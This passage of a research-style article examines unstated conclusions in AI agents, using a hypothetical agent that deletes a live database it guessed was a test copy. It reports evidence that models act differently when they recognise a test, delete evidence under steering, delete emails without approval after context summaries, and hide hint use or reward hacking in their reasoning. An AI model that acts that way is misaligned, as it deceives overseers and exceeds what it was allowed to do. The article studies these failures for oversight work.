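| Contains "test" | Overwritten with its value under the neutral name | 0.15 |

Write *Y*(*c*, *m*) for the probability of deletion when the cue is *c* (1 if the name contains "test", 0 if it doesn't) and the state carrying the conclusion is *m*. That state takes the value *m*₁ when the cue is present and *m*₀ when it is absent. Then:

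- Total effect: *Y*(1, *m*₁) − *Y*(0, *m*₀) = 0.60 − 0.08 = 0.52
- Effect through the conclusion: *Y*(1, *m*₁) − *Y*(1, *m*₀) = 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45
- Effect by other routes: *Y*(1, *m*₀) − *Y*(0, *m*₀) = 0.15 − 0.08 = 0.07

The last two add up to the total, and the conclusion accounts for about 87% of it. If overwriting the state had lowered the probability only from 0.60 to 0.58, the conclusion would account for 0.02, and habit or some other route for the remaining 0.50. An engineer might still read "disposable" from the hidden state, but correcting that conclusion would save very few databases.

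The split depends on the order of the changes. An engineer could instead keep the neutral name and insert the state for "disposable". If that gave a deletion probability of 0.40, the effect through the conclusion would be 0.40 − 0.08 = 0.32, and the other routes would account for 0.20. The two answers differ when the cue and the conclusion reinforce each other, for example if the agent is most likely to delete the data when it has concluded that the data is disposable and the name also matches a clean-up rule. Both answers are correct, but anyone who reports only one should state which order they used.

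The choice of which state to overwrite matters more. If that state also encodes the fact that the name contains "test", overwriting it blocks the habit as well, and 0.45 is too high. The figure is too low if the model has a second copy of the conclusion at another token, perhaps where the database appears again in a list of large files, because the overwrite leaves that copy intact.

Measuring these probabilities also takes many runs, because an agent's path to the deletion varies. With 100 replays per condition, the 0.07 has a standard error of about 0.045, so it is hard to distinguish from zero. With 1,000, the standard error falls to about 0.014.

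### "This is a test"

The most closely studied conclusion of this kind in large commercial models is "this is a test". Developers care about it because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every safety test and still misbehave in use. A model may also recognise a test without stating so in its output.

For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers picked 14 directions in the model's hidden states that seemed related to recognising a test. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The researchers made the other four by subtracting the hidden states for one sentence from those for its opposite, for example a sentence about an AI "undergoing testing" and one about an AI talking with a user. They then inhibited each direction at every token while the model handled scenarios that tempted it to misbehave.

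| Scenarios | Stated that it was a test | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions, direction inhibited | Misaligned actions by the older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 "honeypots", such as a chance to delete evidence | Over 80% | 0 | 8–9% at most | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0 | A few percent at most | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | Not given |

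Inhibiting any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often on the honeypots, but inhibiting only some of them led to misaligned actions, mostly in 1 to 5% of cases. As a control, the researchers inhibited ten random features, using vectors of the same size as those for the chosen features. This reduced mentions of tests by a smaller amount and produced no misaligned actions, so the size of the intervention probably doesn't fully explain the result. The control is a better match for the ten chosen features than for the four sentence-based directions, whose sizes the researchers did not standardise.

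Most of this evidence concerns a conclusion the model wrote down. Sonnet 4.5 stated its suspicion in over 80% of the honeypots, and writing it down may itself have kept the model from misbehaving. Anthropic raises this possibility about a related set of longer simulated conversations, where behaviour tended to be worse when there was less talk of tests.

One honeypot comes closer to a latent conclusion. The model plays a company assistant that has been sharing proprietary techniques with students, and a maintenance window lets it delete the incriminating files without leaving a record. Without steering, the model refused and did not mention a test. When Anthropic inhibited a direction for "undergoing testing," the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. An unstated belief that this was a test may therefore have contributed to the refusal. But the steered model also deleted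 the files without reasoning about them in writing, which is unusual when it misbehaves unprompted, and Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may simply have impaired its reasoning. The result also comes from a single transcript, and the steering vector was one of those that the random control did not match in size.

The researchers also looked at runs without steering. They sampled 1,000 responses to the honeypots from an earlier version of the model and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the activity of four features predicted slightly better than chance whether the model had behaved well. Neither the side effects of steering nor a written statement about the test can explain this result, but it is only a weak correlation. Together with the inhibition results, it is reasonable evidence that unstated recognition of a test has some influence on Sonnet 4.5 but does not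 account for most of its good behaviour.

Anthropic repeated the inhibition experiment on Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Inhibition led to "modest increases" in certain forms of misbehaviour in Opus 4.6, according to a passage the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026). *Anthropic Published Yudkowsky’s Case*, a critical essay, identifies the largest rises as cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts, the standing instructions a deployer gives a model. Inhibition had a similar effect on Sonnet 4.5 in the longer simulated conversations, where the model went along with harmful instructions more often but did not pursue harmful goals of its own. Mowshowitz agrees that the effect on test results is small so far. He expects future Opus models to recognise tests more often and mention it less, partly because it will be too obvious to need saying.

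In June 2026, Anthropic found that the internal states of Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use, again with only modest effects on behaviour. The newest figures are higher, but they measure something else. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge scored how far the model had treated the situation as a test. In 43% of the transcripts, the judge connected that recognition to a concrete choice the model made. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that the system card barely estimates how the recognition changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse. The objection is fair, because finding a plausible link between an internal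 state and a choice does not test whether changing the state would change the choice.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measures an effect on behaviour by changing the prompt. In a programming environment that tempts models to cheat, peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice emphasises that this was a quick experiment on one environment, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large, and it shows that the information changes Fable 5.2's behaviour once the model has it. Because the prompt supplied the information, the experiment doesn't measure how often the model reaches the same conclusion unaided, or how much of the effect passes through any particular hidden state.

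Recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes work by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in which Gemini recognised that scenarios were artificial and sometimes behaved worse. It took more unethical actions when it believed the scenario was a puzzle or a hacking exercise, and in one case it treated blackmail as the puzzle's solution. Concluding "this is a test of my conduct" affects behaviour differently from concluding "this is a puzzle to solve", so a single direction labelled "test awareness" may combine states that push behaviour in opposite directions. That might be one reason only some of Anthropic's directions affected misaligned actions.

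### Beliefs that barely move the action

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) measured how much the beliefs a player ought to use affected a model's moves, whereas the Sonnet 4.5 research began from a belief suspected of influencing behaviour. The paper tested three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, on three games with important hidden information.

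In the simplest game, two players choose A or B at the same time in each round, and a table gives the points for each combination. The model can see the table and all past moves, but not the fixed probabilities its opponent uses to choose. The second game is a simplified poker for three players, with 20 numbered cards and up to three rounds of betting. In the third, The Chameleon, every player but one gets a secret word. Each player offers a one-word clue, and they then vote on who doesn't know the word.

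The researchers trained simple probes to read the hidden facts from the model's internal state just before it chose a move, and separately asked the model to state the same facts. The probes were more accurate than the model's answers on four of the five targets: the opponent's strategy, the theoretically balanced strategies for both players, an opponent's card, and the identity of the chameleon. The exception was the secret word. An ordinary probe did not suit that target, so the researchers used a cruder method that compared the internal state with the model's representation of each candidate word.

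So the models' internal states contained information that their answers left out. Whether this information amounts to a belief is less certain. The probes learned from thousands of games labeled with the correct answers, while the models had to answer without such practice. A probe trained this way can learn to combine clues that the model never combines. Sobotka and colleagues reduced but did not eliminate this risk by using only linear probes, which can do little more than add up weighted numbers.

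The probes also did worse when the inference took more steps and as the games went on. When identifying the opponent's type took one step, probes on the larger models were right more than 75% of the time. With two steps, accuracy fell below 65%, and with three it was sometimes close to chance. In Llama, the opponent's first and most recent moves were the easiest to read from the hidden state, and the middle ones were the hardest. The researchers also compared each change in the probe's reading with the change required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. At first, the probes' correlation with Bayes' rule was much higher than that of the models' verbal answers, but it fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the simplest game and by the third turn of the other two.

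They then steered the models, using the probe's weights as the steering vector. In poker, for example, they pushed the hidden state towards "the opponent has a high card" and checked whether the model's bets moved closer to those it made when the opponent really had one. In the simplest game, steering moved play in the right direction in about 70% of trials, where 50% would be chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the figure was about 50%. Even the 70% result is weaker evidence than it seems, because any movement in the right direction counted as a success, however small.

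Writing the same beliefs into the prompt changed the models' choices much more, but neither the models that saw the written belief nor those that relied on their internal state consistently scored more points. One reason was a bias towards whichever move the prompt listed first. The models often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best reply to the opponent's strategy, as read by the probe, but they gave B much less when B was the best reply, even when the probe's reading clearly favoured it. Stating the belief in the prompt partly corrected this bias.

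A model can therefore contain a correct conclusion that has little effect on what the model does, as in Okcu and colleagues' maze. Someone who reads "this database is live" from an agent's hidden state can't assume that the agent will avoid damaging the database.

The steering may also be weak because the probe's direction, though it predicts the hidden fact, isn't the one the rest of the network uses. Pushing along it would then do nothing to the model's play. Sobotka and colleagues' result is good evidence that these probe directions have little effect on play, but weaker evidence that the models ignore what they have inferred. All three models are also small by late-2026 standards, and in the simplest game the prompt made them answer with a single letter, so they couldn't reason in writing from the belief to the move.

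Because internal and written beliefs differ, making agents state their conclusions also has a possible drawback. If the database agent had to write "this is a disposable test copy", a reviewer could catch the mistake, but writing the sentence might also make the agent more likely to go through with the deletion. Something therefore needs to check an agent's stated premises before the agent acts.

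### What an intervention can break

Steering has no effect if it is too weak and makes the model incoherent if it is too strong. Anthropic's researchers adjusted the strength by hand to get the largest visible effects without badly degrading the output, and they excluded garbled transcripts from the analysis. This is reasonable in exploratory work, but choosing a strength because it produces a large effect tends to exaggerate that effect. Sobotka and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing the strength on 50 separate trials. Discarding garbled runs can also distort a comparison if steering garbles hard cases more often than easy ones.

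A model can give a coherent answer even when an experiment has pushed its internal state outside the normal range. Lindsey and colleagues made Haiku give a synonym instead of an opposite by activating the synonym features at six times their normal strength, and the answer did not change until the strength reached about four times normal. Replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state also took a stronger intervention than replacing it with California. An effect that appears only at several times the normal strength shows what the network can do when altered that much, which may have little to do with what it did in the original run.

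The technique Lindsey and colleagues used produces some apparent confirmations by itself. It holds features fixed up to a chosen layer, so certain effects on other features below that layer have to agree with the graph. The researchers therefore gave most weight to changes in what the model wrote, which the method does not force to match the graph. They also labelled and grouped the features before measuring the results, so they could not fit the labels to the outcome.

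A vector can also represent more than the concept it is named for. If the direction for "this is a test" also contained some of "behave ethically", inhibiting it would cause misconduct whether or not the model's belief about being tested affected its behaviour. Anthropic considers this unlikely, since neither the paired sentences nor the features it used refer to good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out. Random vectors don't control for this, because they are unlikely to represent ethical behaviour. A better control would be to inhibit a direction for ethical behaviour that is unrelated to tests and see whether the same pattern appears.

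The database agent's "disposable" direction might likewise represent "delete things". An engineer with access to the hidden states could check this by steering the agent along that direction in a task where the right action is to archive a disposable file. The agent should still archive the file if the direction represents "disposable", but not if it represents "delete things". The engineer should also insert the state into runs with a neutral host name to see whether it can cause a deletion without the cue. If suppressing the state has no effect, the engineer should look for copies at other tokens and layers before concluding that the agent acted from habit.

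## What happens to an unstated conclusion over an agent's many steps?

In the invented example, the agent deletes the database a few sentences after misreading the host name. But many agents work for hours, and a guess made in the first few minutes can still affect what they do at the end.

Suppose the company gives its maintenance agent a longer job, cutting storage costs on all its machines. At step 3 the agent reads the name "orders-test-02" and silently concludes that the database is a disposable test copy. At step 9 it turns off the database's nightly backup to save space. By step 40 the agent's history has grown too long, and the software replaces it with a summary. At step 60 the agent passes its list of deletions to a second agent, which carries them out overnight.

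### While the host name stays in the input

Until step 40, the conclusion can survive without being written down. Later tokens can still draw on the hidden states at the host name. If the software no longer stores those states, the model recomputes them from the same text and gets practically the same ones. The model can also infer the conclusion again at a later token, because the host name is still in the text.

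New evidence can't erase the first reading. If the agent finds an inventory entry at step 30 that lists the database as live, the hidden states at the earlier mention of the host name don't change. The model can only correct the first reading at later tokens, and whether it does depends on how heavily it weighs the inventory entry against the name.

### Do agents settle early?

An early mistake does more damage if the agent builds on it and stops looking for anything that would contradict it. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked in a model's hidden states for signs that the agent had settled on a conclusion in this way. They gave 100 questions from the HotpotQA benchmark, half easy and half hard, to Llama 3.1 70B, which could search for and read documents. They ran each question ten times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words.

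For each question, they took the hidden state at the last token the model wrote in a given step and compared it across the runs. With *n* runs and hidden states *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, their measure is

similarity = 2 / (*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ (*h*ᵢ · *h*ⱼ) / (|*h*ᵢ| |*h*ⱼ|)

where the sum covers every pair of runs, 45 pairs if all ten have reached that step. Two vectors that point in the same direction score 1. Mehta and Datta then measured how much the ten finished runs differed in length, by dividing the standard deviation of the number of steps by the mean.

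Questions whose runs had more similar hidden states at step 4 also had runs of more consistent length. The correlation between similarity and variation in run length was *r* = −0.35 at layer 40, across the 94 questions with enough data, so similarity accounts for about 12% of the variance between questions. The researchers found this result by scanning 55 combinations of step and layer, and it remained significant after they corrected for the number of combinations. On the same questions, two other models showed the same pattern, with correlations as strong as −0.65 for Qwen 2.5 72B and −0.36 for Phi-3 14B at step 4. On the StrategyQA benchmark, Llama's correlation reached −0.83 at step 3.

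Much of this may have little to do with an agent reaching a conclusion. Runs that retrieve the same documents tend to have similar hidden states and to continue in similar ways. Mehta and Datta found that the similarity of the retrieved text (*r* = −0.63) predicted the variation in length better than the hidden states did. Once they controlled for that similarity, the hidden states predicted almost nothing.

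The HotpotQA result also came entirely from the easy questions, where the correlation was −0.57, compared with −0.02 on the hard ones. This seriously limits the measure's usefulness for difficult jobs.

The measure also doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Llama was usually right on 62 of the questions, and on 21 others its runs mostly agreed on an answer but were usually wrong. Average similarity was 0.90 in the first group and 0.93 in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. If ten copies of the database agent all read "test" as "disposable", their hidden states might be very similar.

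In a further experiment, Mehta and Datta told the model after step 3 to commit to a reasoning strategy. Its runs varied 28% less in length than when it got filler text with the same number of tokens, but its answers were no more accurate. The reduction relative to the standard agent, which got no extra text, was not statistically significant after correction.

Mehta and Datta call settling premature only when an agent settles before gathering or using evidence that would have changed its course. They never observed an agent doing this. To test for it directly, researchers could give the agent the decisive evidence at different steps and check whether it has less effect when it arrives later.

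### When a question should stay closed

It is usually good for an agent to treat questions as settled. An agent that reopened every question at every step would never finish, and it gains nothing by measuring a disk again if nothing has changed. The harm comes when an agent treats a question as settled without enough evidence to settle it.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) makes this distinction precise. Let *S* be the set of possible states of the agent's environment, *σ* the subset that could have produced what the agent has observed, and *φ* the subset in which some claim is true. The evidence establishes the claim if every state in *σ* is also in *φ*, and refutes it if none is. Otherwise the claim is open. A live database can have "test" in its host name, so the host name leaves the claim "this database is disposable" open.

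Under the paper's standard, an agent may act on a claim once the evidence establishes it or the user has answered the question. It may also act if it has disclosed its doubt and the action can be undone. The database agent could turn off the backup for a night if it told someone it was unsure, but it could not delete the data while still unsure.

Applied strictly, this standard would rarely let an agent act on evidence alone, because even an inventory can be wrong. Someone has to decide which possibilities are worth considering, and that depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a query takes ten seconds and would reveal the error, and losing the orders would mean 40 hours of work, the query is worth making whenever the chance of error exceeds one in 14,400. A guess based on a host name is far more likely to be wrong than that. The same guess is good enough for deciding which database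 to inspect first, so a conclusion that was reasonable at step 3 can be premature at step 60 even though the evidence hasn't changed.

### What a summary keeps

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent's history approaches that limit, the software usually asks the model to summarise its work, discards the history and continues from the summary. This process, called compaction, also discards the hidden states computed from the old text. After step 40, the conclusion about the database can therefore survive only through text. The summary may include the host name, from which the model can repeat the inference, or a decision based on the inference, such as "delete orders-test-02".

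Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested compaction on long jobs in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, using models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In one benchmark, the agent had to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no implementation derived from the original. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. If every summary dropped a third of the remaining rules, fewer than 2% would be left after ten summaries, rather than about a third. A rule that survives the first summary therefore seems fairly likely to survive later ones, although the runs long enough to need ten summaries may differ from the rest.

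Even so, the two models with the largest context windows scored about the same no matter how early compaction began. Salle and colleagues attribute this partly to the files the agent had saved, which it could reread. The loss was greater for information that existed only in the conversation. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

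An unstated conclusion isn't recorded in the files or the conversation, but work based on it can be. A clean-up script that lists the database "orders-test-02" will still be on disk however many times the conversation is summarized. The agent can reread the script and carry on, but it can't look up why the database is on the list.

A written conclusion can also disappear. Salle and colleagues removed the model's written reasoning from the history before the history was summarized. GPT-5.4's score on reproducing machine learning papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did not fall. The evidence is thin, with only three papers and two runs for each, but it suggests that some agents rely on reasoning that their actions and tool results don't preserve.

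When a summary drops an instruction, an agent can also lose its last protection against a bad guess. In *Lost in Context Compaction (2026)*, researchers asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act without approval. It deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the instruction was missing from the summary. If the company had told the database agent to ask before deleting anything, a summary could omit that rule but keep the list of deletions.

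Choosing a more careful agent may not help if another model writes the summaries. *Governance Decay* (2026) paired different summarising models with different agents. When the model GLM wrote the summary, each agent broke the rules in 7 to 13% of runs. But GLM broke them in 53% of runs when it worked from a summary by DeepSeek.

### How a guess becomes a fact

The summary at step 40 might include the line "Remaining: delete the test database orders-test-02". Until then, the agent had written only the database's name. By calling it a "test database", the agent writes down part of its conclusion, but as a plain description, with no sign that it was a guess.

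A guess can lose its uncertainty even before it reaches a summary, because a tool call names one action and doesn't record how close the model came to choosing another. When an agent chooses deletion, it writes the same command whether the chance of that choice was 60% or 99%. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that the same happens with search queries, database fields and intermediate answers. The next part of the system may assume that a result is well-founded because it is well-formed. They propose passing along a signal of the first model's uncertainty, taken from its hidden states. In their experiments, models that received an uncertainty signal were less overconfident. A company that rents its model usually couldn't build this, because it has no access to the hidden states.

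When an agent does state its doubt, a short handoff to another agent may omit it. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 scenarios in which one agent passes information to another. Each included facts needed for the next task and phrases that qualified or restricted some of the information, such as "probably", "not confirmed" or "for the coordinator only". A language model, checked against human ratings, scored how well each phrase survived, from 0 (absent) to 1 (intact). The average was about 0.80 in free-form handoffs of any length. With a limit of 25 words, it fell to about 0.57, while nearly all the facts survived. These averages combine hedges with privacy restrictions, the study's main concern, so the scores for hedges alone may be higher or lower.

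Long-term memory can do the same without a word limit. Products such as mem0 and LangMem use a language model to turn conversations into short "facts". In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave them conversations in which someone mentioned that a fictional employee, Alice, had been promoted to administrator. Her access was later reduced, but the conversations didn't include the change. Both products stored the promotion as a plain fact. An agent relying on these records then granted 11 of 16 access requests with mem0 and 12 with LangMem. It granted none when the conversation included the change.

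Whether the models granted requests depended largely on how the claim was worded. When Kwon put "Alice's clearance is admin" directly into the prompt, all five models granted 81% of the requests. With "Alice is probably an admin", the two Claude models granted none, and the other three granted 24 to 40%. "Reportedly" reduced approvals little or not at all. Asking the memory software to preserve the speaker's doubt cut wrongful approvals from 45% to 10%. Giving the agent a reliable staff directory as a second source eliminated them in the three models tested. Kwon built these scenarios to expose the failure, so the rates don't show how often it happens in practice.

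An agent's memory can also record the agent's own suggestion as someone else's decision. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested seven models with seven ways of writing memories. Some cases involved assistant suggestions that the user had never accepted. Across all cases in which the source gave no authority for an action, the models stored the claim only 26% of the time, but about two thirds of those memories implied more authority than the source had. For example, "The assistant suggested deleting the database" might become "the user decided to delete the database".

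Zhan and colleagues then gave agents memories that did not indicate their source, so the agents had no way to tell whether the user had authorised an action. They took the action in 50% of cases when it was unauthorised, and nearly as often when it was authorised. Mentioning the source in the memory's text lowered the unauthorised rate only to about 40%, while an explicit label for its authority lowered it to 6%.

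### When the memory is out of date

In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested how four small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, handled stored facts that were no longer true. When the outdated memory was the only source, the models followed it in 92 to 100% of cases. That isn't very surprising, since nothing in the prompt indicated that the memory was out of date, and the test gave the models no way to look for another source.

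The results were more worrying in a second set of tests, where the prompt also included the current value from an authoritative source. The 8-billion-parameter model never followed a plain outdated note, but it always followed one that the researchers had made look more trustworthy, mainly by dating it later than the correct value. A one-day difference caused most of the effect. The larger models read dates more accurately than the smaller ones, which may be why misleading dates affected them more.

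This could easily happen in the database case. A summary written today has today's date, even if it rests on a guess from a years-old name. The inventory entry listing the database as live is from last year, when someone moved the orders. An agent that prefers the newest source would believe the summary. In another of Hu and Ramachandran's tests, labelling each item with its true source and date raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41% to 95%. Larger models may behave differently, and the tested models read fixed text rather than querying a live system.

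### The second agent

At step 60, the second agent gets the line "Delete the test database orders-test-02" without the history that led to it. The error is still easy to catch, as it was at every earlier point.

| Point in the run | What the text contains | What could still catch the error |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3: the agent reads the list | The host name | A query to the inventory |
| Step 9: it turns off the backup | A command with no reason | A rule that the agent must first show the data is disposable |
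| Step 40: it writes the summary | "Delete the test database" | A comparison with the full history, where only the name supports "test" |
| Step 60: it hands over the job | The same instruction, without the history | A query to the inventory, or a look for recent orders |
| After the deletion | An instruction and an agent that followed it | Nothing; the newest backup dates from before step 9 |

The query is no harder to run at step 60 than at step 3, but the second agent has less reason to run it. The first agent was relying on a suggestive name, while the second has an instruction from a colleague that describes the database as a test copy.

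For the second agent, the conclusion is no longer latent, because its input states it. A reviewer who reads only that agent's log will find a stated premise and a correctly executed order. To find the mistake, the reviewer would have to trace "test database" back through the handoff and the summary to a history in which no one gave a reason for the phrase. A record of each claim's source would shorten that search, but only if it marked the claim as a guess.

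### Does removing the mistake from the history help?

Suppose an engineer notices at step 45 that the database is live. If the engineer removes the mistaken steps from the agent's history and lets it continue, the backup will still be off, and the agent will have no record of having turned it off.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested a similar kind of editing. They started from 319 saved moments when an agent had entered a wrong value in a grid, such as a weekly plan. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 took over from the same point, with the wrong value still in the grid but with different versions of the history. The researchers measured how many of the next few entries were correct at the end.

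With the original history, the models got 50% of those entries right. When the researchers rewrote the mistaken step so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value, accuracy fell to 44%. When they left the mistake visible and added a truthful note with the correct value, accuracy rose to 66%, compared with 51% for an empty note of the same length. Seeing the right answer was not enough, since the rewritten step also contained it. The models may have treated that step as finished work and not returned to it, though some of the loss was on entries the edit had not touched.

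A second experiment used 65 tasks in simulated everyday apps. The researchers varied the message that reported whether a database write had worked and, separately, whether the write was really in the database. The table gives the share of tasks the two models completed.

| | Write missing from the database | Write present |
|---|---|---|
| **Message reports success** | 28% | 49% |
| **Message reports failure** | 45% | 38% |

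A false report of success lowered performance by 17 percentage points, and a false report of failure lowered it by 10. After a false report of failure, Claude Sonnet 5 often repeated work that was already done. In tasks where the write had added a record, the model added an exact copy in 51% of runs, compared with 4% after a true report of success.

Such mismatches also occur when no experimenter introduces them. In earlier, unedited runs of the grid task, the agents declared the job finished 1,074 times. In 393 of those cases, the grid contained a wrong value that the system had confirmed as entered.

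The grid experiment doesn't show that truth alone made the difference, because the note also came from a user and left the error visible, while the false step appeared to be the agent's own work. In addition, most of the note's benefit was at the entry it corrected, and many runs hit a step limit. Pakhomov and colleagues rewrote steps instead of deleting them, so their results are only indirect evidence about deletion. But deleting a step, like rewriting one, leaves the world unchanged and can hide evidence that something needs repair.

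Unstated conclusions are even harder to clean up, because no step in the history contains them. Even if an engineer removed every plan to delete the database and the command that turned off its backup, the agent might read the name "orders-test-02" again and conclude that the database holds only test data. A better correction would leave the history alone and add a note that orders-test-02 holds live orders despite its name, that step 9 turned off its backup by mistake, and that the backup is still off.

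## How often does written reasoning leave out what moved the model?

Anyone looking for the database agent's mistake would start with what the agent wrote, but its three sentences about disk space left out the premise that mattered. How often this happens is hard to measure, because a researcher has to know what influenced a model before checking whether the text mentions it. Most studies therefore plant a cue and measure its effect.

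### The hint test

A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks again with a hint that points to an option it didn't choose, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably moved it. The disclosure rate is the share of these switched answers whose written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They built biases into prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on one suite of tasks, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026). The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers without mentioning the bias.

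In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave six kinds of hint to models trained to reason at length. Young (2026) summarises the results in *Lie to Me*. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the omissions were probably not due to lack of space.

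Chen and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers would improve disclosure. Disclosure improved a little, then levelled off. Such training can also teach a model to reward hack, scoring well through a shortcut its trainers did not intend. When training made models exploit hints in this way, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young ran the hint test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The five types of written hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of the total. The table gives the percentage of those runs in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint, judged in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the answer depended on the hint. The second searched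 for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The question's metadata includes an answer key | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
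| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4 | 88.4 |
| All five | 69.7 | 82.6 |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as acknowledging a hint. Models nearly always mentioned the professor, but Sonnet often judged that the professor's opinion was not a reason for the answer. The choice of judge can change which model looks best. In Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other. Sonnet's rates for individual models ranged from 40% to 90%, with no clear relation to model size.

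By Sonnet's count, the hint changed the answer and the model failed to acknowledge it in roughly one in ten of all runs with a written hint. The low acknowledgement rate for hints about an earlier answer is a bad sign for agents, which often read their own past decisions in summaries. An agent that finds "delete the test database" in its summary is in a similar position to a model told it already chose C, although Young tested single questions, not long jobs.

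Whether a reviewer sees a disclosure also depends on which text they read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used keywords to sort 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. In 55% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its final response, and in 12% it mentioned the hint in neither. A company that keeps only the final responses would lose most of the disclosures.

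### Hints and the models of 2026

*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that the hint test is still informative. All 30 models it covered, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, followed some wrong hints. This contradicts Anthropic's reports on several newer models, which stated that the test had become uninformative because the models rarely followed hints. One hint puts a black square beside the right answer in ten worked examples, and then beside a wrong option in the real question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the square on 24% of eligible questions, though no instruction mentioned it.

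OpenAI's GPT-5 acknowledged hints fairly often, while the newer GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints at some of the highest rates in the study and rarely acknowledged them. Some acknowledgements may be missing, however, because OpenAI shows users only a summary of its models' reasoning. OpenAI can see the full reasoning, and it reported a decline in how well monitors could use the reasoning of the later GPT-6 Astra, which also suggests that disclosure fell.

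All 30 models in the replication disclosed the hint more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The median gap was 34 percentage points, or 19 after the researchers dropped questions that the model sometimes got right with no hint. A model that follows a correct hint can often justify the answer with a sound argument that doesn't rely on the hint. Most cues in ordinary work point to the right answer, so tests that use only wrong hints, like Young's, probably overstate how often models disclose what influenced them.

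The researchers could not reproduce the 39% figure for DeepSeek-R1. Their main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, gave R1 a much higher rate, while the older Claude 3 Opus gave one close to 39%. On a contract-law question, R1 analysed the law, chose B and added that the question's metadata confirmed the choice. The two judges disagreed about whether the answer depended on the metadata, and we cannot tell from the text alone which was right.

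### An omitted input and an omitted inference

Disclosure rates for hints don't estimate how often agents leave out conclusions, because a hint is an input, a conclusion is an inference, and a model can disclose either one without the other. If the database agent had written that it chose the database because of its host name, it would have passed a hint test on the name without stating its premise, "this is a disposable test copy." Stating only the premise would have given the reviewer what they needed, but the agent would have failed the test.

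*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that the test can also attribute a changed answer to a hint that did not cause it, because the model might have given the same answer without the hint. The Redwood researchers took questions that Claude Opus 4.1 had got wrong and asked them again without a hint. It got about 31% of them right.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the test confuses a false account with an incomplete one. A network does many computations in parallel, and a few sentences can't report them all. They tested three small models, two Llamas and a Gemma, and the hint test classified at least 80% of the switched answers as unfaithful. They then sampled 128 responses to each question and asked how likely it was that at least one of *k* responses would mention the hint. With *n* responses that switched to the hinted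 answer, of which *c* mentioned the hint, the estimate is

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*. For a professor's hint, this reached almost 0.9 for Gemma at *k* = 16, though it stayed below 0.5 for the Llamas. For hints in metadata or marked by black squares, extra attempts made little difference.

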